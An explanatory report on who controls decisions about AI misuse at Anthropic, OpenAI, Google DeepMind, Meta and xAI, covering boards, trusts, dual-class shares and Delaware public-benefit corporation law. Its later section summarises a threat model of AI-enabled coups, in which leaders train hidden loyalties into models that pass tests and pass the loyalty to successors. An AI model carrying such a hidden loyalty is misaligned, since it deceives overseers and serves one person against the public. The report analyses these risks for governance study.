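# Executives, boards and trusts as safeguards against the misuse of AI

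## What is left to the judgement of AI executives, and who can overrule them?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which makes Grok and was acquired by the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. A model that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a network can also help an attacker find it. Laws only partly determine who may use these models and for what. Company leaders decide much of the rest through policies that they write and can change, so the protection these policies give depends on who the leaders are and who can overrule them.

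### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse means harmful use of an AI system, and company leaders stand in a different position depending on who commits it.

AI executives act as gatekeepers for ordinary customers. A fraudster may want thousands of tailored letters, or a hacker may want a way into a hospital's records. Both are already breaking the law, and the company has little to gain from their business. Its executives decide how hard to look for such people and how many honest users to inconvenience in the process.

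A government is harder to refuse than other customers because it is a large buyer and can punish a supplier in ways they can't. It may want a model to track protesters through camera footage or to choose targets for a weapon. Either use may already be legal in that country, or parliament may vote to make it legal. Where the use is legal, the supplier's refusal may be the only limit left.

Outsiders can misuse a model without an account. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service may steal its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and run the copy without the company's filters or monitoring. A usage policy, a company's rules on what customers may do with its models, will not stop a thief. The important decision here is how much to spend on security and how much to slow down the company's own researchers to improve it.

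The people who run an AI company can misuse what it builds. A chief executive could use an unreleased model for private business or political ends, or have engineers build a hidden bias into a chatbot that millions of people consult. Filters, monitoring and usage policies depend on leaders who want to apply them. The public has to rely on somebody with the power to stop those leaders, or on an employee who finds out about the misuse and speaks up.

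### What company leaders decide for themselves

The usage policy is the most visible of these decisions. A company writes it, interprets it, and may agree to exceptions for particular customers. Criminal and privacy law apply to what customers do, but a wide range of dangerous conduct is still lawful, and the company decides which of it to allow.

A developer's contracts with armies and police forces follow from its policy but can differ from it. The developer is normally free to refuse a sale, and if it does sell, it negotiates the terms with the buyer, often in private. In the United States, the president's emergency powers over industrial production limit this freedom.

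Companies differ in who decides whether to release a new model to everyone, to a chosen few, or to nobody, and some have hardly specified it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. For Anthropic, Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on release decisions.

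Leaders also decide whether to pause training. No American statute requires a developer to stop when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own. A company that pauses bears the expense alone and may lose its lead over rivals. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. The warning does not specify when Anthropic would do so.

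The least visible decision concerns a model's instructions. Developers place a hidden text, the system prompt, before each conversation to tell the model how to behave, and a few people can change it in minutes. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Users noticed because the answers were absurd. A subtler change might well have gone unnoticed, and a slant that engineers train into the weights would not show in the prompt. Laws against deceiving consumers may cover some of this, but regulators cannot act until somebody detects the change.

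### Who answers to whom

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, who form the board. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and other officers run the business from day to day on authority that the board delegates. Boards meet rarely compared with the pace of the work they oversee. Meta's board met eight times in 2025, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a listed company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. Directors will therefore never see most decisions about customers and prompts unless an officer brings them to the board.

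Directors and officers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and those it serves. Shareholders can sue over a breach of this duty, but people harmed by a misused model generally cannot sue on that ground.

Even shareholders seldom win such a suit over an ordinary business decision, because under the business judgement rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A judge will not weigh the merits of the decision unless the plaintiff first rebuts that presumption, for instance by showing a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. The rule does not excuse deliberately breaking the law, but it protects a board's lawful decision to sign a lucrative military contract or to turn one down. Fiduciary duty therefore probably will not force companies to be careful, as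 some hope, or greedy, as others fear.

Shareholders' access to the courts is also more limited at SpaceX. Its *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, lists among the risks to investors that the bylaws restrict where and how shareholders may bring claims and require arbitration for some.

Voting control means holding enough votes, usually more than half, to decide the matters shareholders vote on. A shareholder can have it without owning most of the company. Many founders keep a class of shares with extra votes and sell the public another class with fewer. At SpaceX, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, so after the public offering Class B has 88.5% of the votes with about 44% of the shares. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026),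 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

### One refusal, followed up the chain

If a defence ministry asks Anthropic to allow a use of Claude that the company's usage policy forbids, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can refuse without approval from anyone outside the company. His refusal stands unless someone with authority over him objects.

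The seven directors are the first people who could object. They can tell Amodei to sign, or replace him with someone who will. But he is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. If the two vote together, a majority against them needs four of the other five directors. Shareholders who resent the lost revenue could sue, but the business judgement rule and Anthropic's legal form would make it hard for them to win. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

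Two groups elect the directors. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. Through a special Class T share, the trust elects and removes a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or sign the contract themselves. To get a different decision, they would have to elect different directors and wait for them to vote. In his interview with Stokel-Walker, Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

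The remaining three directors depend on a general vote of shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders control that vote through their company, Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote. Each founder who is still a member has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so four of the seven can decide. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one else will be able to outvote them. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Only then could outside investors decide the result; otherwise, those who dislike the refusal can complain or sell their shares.

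A decision to accept the contract would be made in the same way and be just as hard to overrule. The arrangement favours whatever the chief executive has already done, because overruling him requires several people to know about the decision, disagree with it, and think it worth a fight over seats on the board.

At OpenAI, the formal path is shorter. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, can appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company, so it could replace a board that backed the wrong answer. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would be reviewing their own judgement. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later.

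At Google DeepMind, there is an extra layer of management between the lab's head and the board. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai can reverse a refusal by Hassabis without involving the board. Pichai answers to Alphabet's directors, and they answer to its shareholders. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the shareholder votes, but neither has a majority alone, so a shareholder override would need both of them, or one of them with the help of other investors.

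Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chief executive and chairman, controls a majority of its shareholder votes. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, puts his share of the votes at 61%, with roughly 13% of the stock. Eleven of the twelve people the board nominated as directors in 2026 count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and they could still formally dismiss him. Boards typically keep that power even in companies with two classes of share, as the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes. But Meta's directors stand for election every year, and Zuckerberg has the votes to replace them.

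The board of a typical public company can fire the chief executive, Sherwood News observes, but at SpaceX Elon Musk can lose that post only with the approval of the Class B shareholders, and he holds most of the Class B shares. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) concludes that only Musk can remove Musk. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that he can also elect and remove a majority of the directors. Whether he refused the ministry or said yes to it, any challenge to his decision within the company would come back to him.

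### Where control lies in each company

Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, so they are exempt from having a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominations committees. Meta has kept an independent majority anyway, while SpaceX intends to rely on the exemption. Anthropic has used it to seat Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

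A supplier can have leverage over an AI company without holding any votes in it. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented computing capacity from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month once the initial discount ended. After the first three months, either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk, who controls SpaceX, has no formal say in Anthropic's usage policy, but he could withdraw a good deal of the capacity on which Claude runs. SpaceX would lose about $15 billion a year in payments if he did.

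Formally, the companies differ most in whether the people with most of the votes also choose the board. They do at Meta and SpaceX, and at Alphabet if Page and Brin agree. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes but choose only a minority of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors with about a quarter of the equity. The figure below for Musk's votes comes from Fortune (2026). The figure for Alphabet is from 2025, and the rest is as of 2026.

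| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who holds the majority of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public-benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; Founder LLC controls the vote on the other three | The board | Founder LLC, with 50.1% on general matters |
| OpenAI | Delaware public-benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The board | No single shareholder; the Foundation owns 26% of the equity |
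| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's chief executive can dismiss the laboratory's head; Alphabet's board can dismiss Alphabet's chief executive | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, with just over half |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Shareholders, every year; Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg, with about 61% |
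| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Class B shareholders elect a majority, and all voting shareholders the rest; Elon Musk controls both votes | Class B shareholders, in effect Musk | Musk, with about 82.4% after the public offering |

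## Why might protection that rests on a few people's values fail?

The public gets protection that no law requires if the few people who decide what the five companies will refuse are careful. The fragility argument holds that this protection will probably not last, even if the people in charge are sincere. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, has made versions of this argument since 2023. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), he accepts that AI companies were right to distrust ordinary corporate governance, in which nobody can effectively enforce a social purpose. But a board free of its investors' influence can still stray from its mission, and he asks who would then have the power and the incentive to stop it.

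The argument contains six claims, each about a different way this protection can fail. A company can be well protected against one of these failures and still be exposed to another.

### Leaders leave

A chief executive can retire, die, sell their stake or lose a boardroom fight. The company's usage policy stays in force when they leave, but their successor can rewrite it, and whoever holds the votes then picks the successor. People who started a company because they worried about AI may hand it to someone qualified mainly by experience running a large business. Tallarita thinks a credible commitment to safety would have to bind a company even after its original decision-makers had left or changed their minds. He calls designing such a commitment very difficult and perhaps impossible.

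Small yearly risks also build up. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 5% chance each year of reversing a particular limit and never restores it. The limit then has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10) and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance of lasting ten years drops to 35%.

The 5% is an assumption, and a real risk would change over time. It would probably jump when a founder left, when the company went public, or when a large customer objected to the limit. Still, a leader who looks safe in any one year may be poor protection over the decades in which people will need it.

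### Money and status change what leaders do

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, sets out their reasoning. If a company avoids a harmful but profitable line of business, a bidder who plans to enter that business can offer shareholders a high price for their shares. Someone with a few hundred shares knows that her choice will not decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the harm and sells, even if she would rather the company stayed out of that business. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and enter the harmful business themselves. They may do so even without a bidder, because many directors believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales' view, that the law obliges them to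 maximise shareholder value.

The commitment in this story disappears without anyone changing their mind about right and wrong, because each person who holds it faces a choice in which keeping it seems to require a sacrifice or to be pointless.

The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of shareholders, but they also gave shares, or rights to future profits, to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any investor does. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving or by cutting off its servers. An employee on salary alone has reason to prefer a cautious employer, since she could lose her job if a gamble failed and would gain little if it succeeded. Owning shares reverses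 that preference, because she would then share in the gains. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, both an investor and a supplier, assured them of jobs. The chapter interprets the episode as drift driven by superstakeholders, but acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside the company.

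Leaders' views may also shift. The chapter describes the founders of both companies as having had both social and commercial motives from the start. OpenAI's founders began with a nonprofit research organisation and added for-profit parts when they concluded that they could not compete without far more capital. Such a step can be sincere, but a founder who believes that the mission needs a leading company can justify almost any contract that keeps the company in the lead. Status could have a similar effect, since a chief executive whom presidents consult has more to lose by refusing than they did as an unknown researcher.

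In the Harvard Business Review article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) concluded from the turmoil at OpenAI that even inventive company structures struggle to contain the profit motive. He wrote that a watertight defence against amoral drift might be possible, but that no corporate planner had yet found one (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

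### Outsiders cannot check a leader's values

A board has to keep discretion over its most important decisions, so whether a company keeps its social purpose depends on who the directors are. "Character, however, is hardly legible from the outside," Tallarita wrote in 2024. Leaders who would give way under pressure can publish the same statement of principle as leaders who would hold to it, because publishing one is easy. Outsiders hear about the refusals a company announces but seldom about the exceptions it grants in private contracts. A refusal that loses the company money is better evidence, although admiration from customers and recruits may make up for some of the loss.

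A clean record is only limited evidence that a leader will keep a limit in future. Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of all leaders have a 1% chance each year of abandoning a limit and the other half have a 9% chance. If a leader has kept the limit for ten years, the probability that they are in the steadier half rises from 50% to about 70%. Years in which nobody offered the leader a good reason to abandon the limit should count for less, since both kinds of leader would have kept it.

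Investors may also favour companies whose commitments are vague. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Tallarita's 2023 article argues that a company whose contracts completely prevented it from pursuing profit would raise less capital than rivals that left the matter ambiguous. If so, the companies that grow large enough to build the most capable models will tend to be those with vague promises.

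Legal reforms that let directors consider the public interest do not necessarily make them protect it. In *Hohfeld in the Boardroom*, Tallarita (2026) uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a duty, which a person must perform, and a privilege, which leaves them free to act or not. A director who has only a privilege to weigh the public interest can disregard it. Tallarita examined three influential proposals for making companies serve groups beyond their shareholders and concluded that such proposals often fail to constrain managers and rest on "risky empirical bets about corporate actors' benevolence".

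### A government can put pressure on one person

If one executive can grant or refuse permission, a government has only one person to win over. It can use contracts and penalties to put pressure on the company, as it can with any supplier, and in a country without independent courts it can also threaten to detain the executive. Giving the decision to a board helps against personal threats, because the government must then persuade or frighten several people. It helps much less against threats to the company itself, because every director has a duty to protect the company.

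In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei explains why so much could depend on a supplier's refusal. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel many people are willing to be. Democracies have rules and habits that keep armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens. AI tools need very few operators, so a government could use them to bypass both restraints. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

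If he is right, a few people at the companies that supply the models would have to do some of the refusing that soldiers, police officers and clerks once did. A government that once had to overcome the reluctance of thousands of people would instead have to overcome that of a few executives and board members. Whether the government should succeed is open to dispute, since nobody elected the executives, but concentrating the power to refuse in so few people is a weakness for anyone who relies on their refusal.

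### A rival may sell what one company refuses

A company's refusal keeps a dangerous service from a buyer only if the buyer can't get it elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies could supply it and that each would refuse with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the buyer finds at least one willing supplier about two times in three. For a 90% chance that all five refuse, each company would have to refuse about 98% of the time.

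Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all five copied the most respected among them, the chance of a joint refusal could be as high as 80%. Competition could instead push that chance below 33%, because each refusal leaves a larger contract for whoever accepts.

Amodei gives an example of how competition might weaken a safeguard against ordinary criminals. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. On some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of answering users. Some other developers use classifiers too, but not all, and Amodei writes that nothing requires a company to keep them. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all the companies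 kept them.

A rival can also hire away the people who know how to build the product. Tallarita thinks Microsoft's plan to hire Altman in 2023 amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Gatti notes that any company that places tight constraints on itself runs this risk, because its talent and knowledge can move to an employer without the same constraints.

A company's refusal may still do some good even if a rival supplies the buyer instead, depending on the buyer and the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one careless supplier. But a defence ministry that has to settle for its second choice may get a weaker model and lose months in switching, and that delay could give courts, journalists or legislators time to act.

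### The leader may be the one who misuses the technology

Amodei does not assume, as the claims so far do, that leaders start out wanting to prevent harm. His essay ranks the actors he fears might use powerful AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He then writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", which he calls awkward for someone in his position to say.

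AI companies control large data centres, train the most capable models and know best how to use them. Some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whose opinions they could try to manipulate through their products. They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least arouse suspicion. Amodei, who heads one of these companies, doubts that ordinary corporate governance can cope with the danger, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. His position gives the admission some weight, though he gives up little by making it.

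*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes in more detail how this could happen. It considers future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace those people with AI systems would no longer need their consent. The report names heads of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt such a coup.

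Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI raises the risk. A leader could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obey only him. He could also have engineers train a hidden loyalty to him into a model. If that model passed its tests and helped to build its successors, it could train the same loyalty into them, until an army or a ministry relied on systems that secretly served him. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them before anyone outside understood what they could do. The argument concerns systems more capable than those available when the report appeared, and it does not show that any executive has tried any of this.

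Adding a second check, such as a board above a safety committee, helps less if both tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose for illustration that each fails to stop a harmful decision 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. But if one person filled both with people who think as he does, the board may miss exactly what the committee missed. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, both fail together in 12% of cases. In the worst case they fail together 20% of the time, and the second check adds no protection.

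Even 20% may be too hopeful when the checks have to stop the person who appointed them. A committee can be good at catching engineers' mistakes, which make up most of its work, but unwilling to defy the chief executive.

### The case for relying on a few people

The best argument for leaving these decisions to company leaders is that nobody can write all the rules in advance. Tallarita himself notes that no contract can specify how to judge the next director's character, when to dismiss a chief executive, or how to balance business against social needs in a particular case. He also thinks that a company bound by too many fixed constraints could not compete in a fast-moving industry, and that some of the constraints might be legally invalid.

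Dangerous uses of AI are especially hard to list. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Natural systems might be unable to break them down. A rule written in 2023 that banned help with a list of known pathogens would not have covered mirror life, but an executive with a general duty to prevent catastrophes could have added it to the list the day after the warning. Discretion also lets a company help a vaccine laboratory that a rigid rule would exclude.

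Gatti points out that broad discretion works reasonably well for investors because markets for capital, labour and corporate control, along with executives' pay, push managers to act in investors' interests. Managers usually gain less from pursuing any other goal. Giving a board discretion over misuse therefore protects the public only if something comparable pushes the board towards the public's interests, or if its members happen to care enough without that pressure.

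Some members may care enough to refuse what the law still allows. A committed founder can do so at once, while legislation takes years. Amodei thinks, for example, that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public places. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe and connect them to build a picture of most citizens' political loyalties. Amodei wants new legislation to prevent such abuses. Until it passes, a supplier that refuses to do the work may be one of the few obstacles. His account of the classifiers also suggests that a company will sometimes accept a measurable cost that no law imposes, although he is describing his own company.

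The third part of the defence uses the theory of amoral drift to argue that concentrated power helps protect a company's limits if investors are the main threat to them. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who wants to keep a company clean could use shares with unequal votes, social commitments in its charter, or a board that outsiders can't easily remove. A bidder can't buy a company whose founder holds most of the votes and refuses to sell. The founder also can't tell himself, as the small shareholder does, that his choice makes no difference. In Hart and Zingales' account, people act on their social preferences to the extent that they feel responsible for the outcome, and a founder with control is responsible for all of it.

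The Harvard chapter argues that a founder's votes do not bind employees or suppliers. A founder can outvote every investor and still lose the engineers and servers the company needs to operate. An older problem is that control protects whatever the founder wants, so the same votes that shield a careful founder from interference also make a reckless or malicious one harder to stop.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry about guardians who do too much. In the abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They have found only one earlier case of this arrangement, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and they judge that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.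 If Fried and Reiter are right, guardians can defeat their own purpose even when they are sincere and hold firm.

Defenders can fairly point out that legislators also leave office, change their minds and respond to money. But repealing a law usually takes a public vote, whereas a company can change its policy overnight. The fragility argument is strongest against relying on a company's promise instead of a law, and much weaker against relying on one until a law is passed. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but he wants governments to take over the job of preventing catastrophic risks.

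### Which premises are open to evidence

The arithmetic in the three main calculations is correct, but the inputs are guesses. It hardly needs proof that leaders eventually leave and that a person with enough power could misuse it. Companies' conduct can give at least partial answers to three factual questions: how often limits change, how much pressure it takes to change them, and whether the people who are supposed to intervene do so.

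| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits depend on particular leaders | A new chief executive or owner soon removes them | They outlast several changes of leader or owner |
| Money wears down commitments | Companies weaken promises once they become expensive | Companies keep them at a large and measurable cost |
| Governments can break a refusal | Leaders give way after a threat | Leaders hold out and the company survives the penalty |
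| Rivals cancel out a refusal | Another supplier soon accepts the terms | The buyer accepts the limit, waits or gets a worse product |
| Checks with a common source fail together | Directors whom a leader chose never overrule that leader | Such directors block a decision that the leader wanted |
| Founder control shields a company's limits | Founder-controlled companies keep costly limits more often than others | They drop them just as often |
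| Discretion catches what rules miss | Leaders refuse harmful uses that no rule mentioned | Leaders mostly use it to make exceptions for large customers |

Companies publicise their refusals and tend to keep their concessions confidential, so the public record probably makes leaders look firmer than they are. The record is least informative about misuse by the leaders themselves. An executive who had trained a hidden loyalty into a model would try to leave no trace, so years without a scandal would not show that nobody had tried it.

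## What do public-benefit corporations and foundation owners achieve outside AI?

The legal arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are only a few years old, but most of their parts were used elsewhere first. Delaware has allowed public-benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, Ben & Jerry's gave independent directors charge of its social mission in 2000, and Danish foundations have controlled large companies for generations. Although none of these organizations had to decide whether an army could use a language model, they did face impatient investors, falling share prices and political quarrels, so their history gives some idea of how much a legal structure adds to a promise.

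### What Delaware law requires of a PBC's directors

The rules take up eight short sections, 361 to 368, of *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code. A company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, usually called its charter. Almost any positive effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, religious or technological, and so does a reduction in harm. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic promises to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording leaves its board to decide what counts as responsible.

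Section 365(a) sets out the board's central duty, which is to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected by the company, and the company's public benefit. It does not rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them, so two boards could give the public benefit very different weights and both claim to have met the duty.

Section 365(b) makes such a claim hard to challenge. A director's decision satisfies the fiduciary duty to shareholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is a low bar, because some sensible person might approve even a poor decision. The section also denies everyone else a legal claim, since directors owe no duty to people merely because they stand to gain from the public benefit or to suffer from the company's conduct.

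Directors who fail to balance competing interests as the law requires will seldom owe damages. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither, provided the director had no conflict of interest. Owning shares in the company does not in itself create such a conflict. Before 2020, this protection applied only if a PBC's charter included it. Now it applies unless the charter removes it.

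Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $100 billion, shareholders of a private PBC would need a stake of $2 billion to sue, while those of a listed one would need $2 million, or 0.002% of the shares. A stock-market listing may increase the pressure for profit, but it also makes it easier for small investors who care about the mission to sue. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation face no minimum when they sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook.

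Every two years, under section 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets its own objectives and its own standards for measuring progress, and the statement must include these, facts based on the standards, and an assessment of the result. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. An AI developer could grant a customer a private exception to its usage policy and withdraw it between statements.

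### Permission to refuse, and permission to accept

The usual argument for the PBC form starts from what directors of an ordinary corporation may not do. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, ran largely as a community service, with most advertisements free to post. eBay owned a minority of the shares and had started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster, who held the rest, responded with several defences, including a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for a shareholder to buy more than a set amount of stock. They said they wanted to protect Craigslist's public-service culture in case eBay ever took over.

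The court struck down the poison pill and cancelled a share issue that had reduced eBay's stake, but allowed a change that made directors harder to replace. It held that directors of a for-profit corporation must "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders" (quoted via an earlier case in Cook (2026), *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*). Newmark and Buckmaster lost despite having nearly all the votes that mattered, because they defended their policy as good for the community without showing how it was good for shareholders.

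The ruling did not make Craigslist charge for its advertisements, and it restricts ordinary boards less than it may seem to. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that these boards may consider other people's interests as long as doing so serves the shareholders financially. A board that turned down a lucrative surveillance contract could say that its best engineers would otherwise leave, or that the scandal would drive away other customers, and the business judgement rule would then protect the decision. A PBC's board could refuse the same contract while admitting that it expected the refusal to make shareholders poorer.

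But the PBC's board could also sign the contract, reasoning that the revenue would pay for safety research or that a less careful supplier would otherwise get the work. Section 365(b) would protect that decision too, if the directors had informed themselves and had no personal stake in the contract. The legal scholar Michael Dorff describes statutes of this kind as "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, writing that at best the statutes help companies that already want to behave responsibly.

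### The first ruling on PBC directors

Delaware's courts took thirteen years to directly address the duties of PBC directors. They first did so on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, and Amy Simmerman helped to draft Anthropic's trust.

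The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students in the United States. The facts come from the shareholders' complaint, which Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook had to take as true at that stage. MPower's loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was about to fall short. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in return for the right to turn nearly $109 million of debt into shares at $2.04 each, compared with the $15.50 a share that investors had paid in 2021.

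The conversion would take the lenders' holding to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote, but MPower never held one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal in March 2025, by which time the conversion price had risen to $2.25. The lenders also obtained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new debt, mergers and the hiring and firing of managers.

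Some of the other shareholders sued. When an ordinary corporation sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Cook held that this rule conflicts with the duty to balance and so does not bind a PBC's directors. He left open whether a court should still ask if the directors' balance was reasonable. He did not need to decide that because the shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for a better financial offer. Section 365(b) therefore protected the committee, and Cook dismissed the whole case.

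No Delaware court has yet made a board give more weight to its public benefit. The plaintiffs before Cook didn't ask for that. They wanted more for their shares, and none of them argued that MPower had neglected its students. In another case, a shareholder might win by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or had never informed themselves about the public benefit. Boards can guard against the second claim with paperwork. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe section 365(b) as in effect a business judgement rule written into statute, and advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests.

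The ruling strengthens directors who want to resist the kind of takeover that drives amoral drift in Hart and Zingales' account. Under it, the directors of a PBC need not sell to the highest bidder, so they are equally free to reject or accept a buyer who means to scrap the company's limits.

### Leaving the form

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed a supermajority vote to stop being a public-benefit corporation (PBC). The 2013 law required approval from the holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares, so any group with slightly more than a third could block the change. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The legislature repealed it in 2020, and the present section 363 only bars nonprofits that issue no stock from merging into a PBC.

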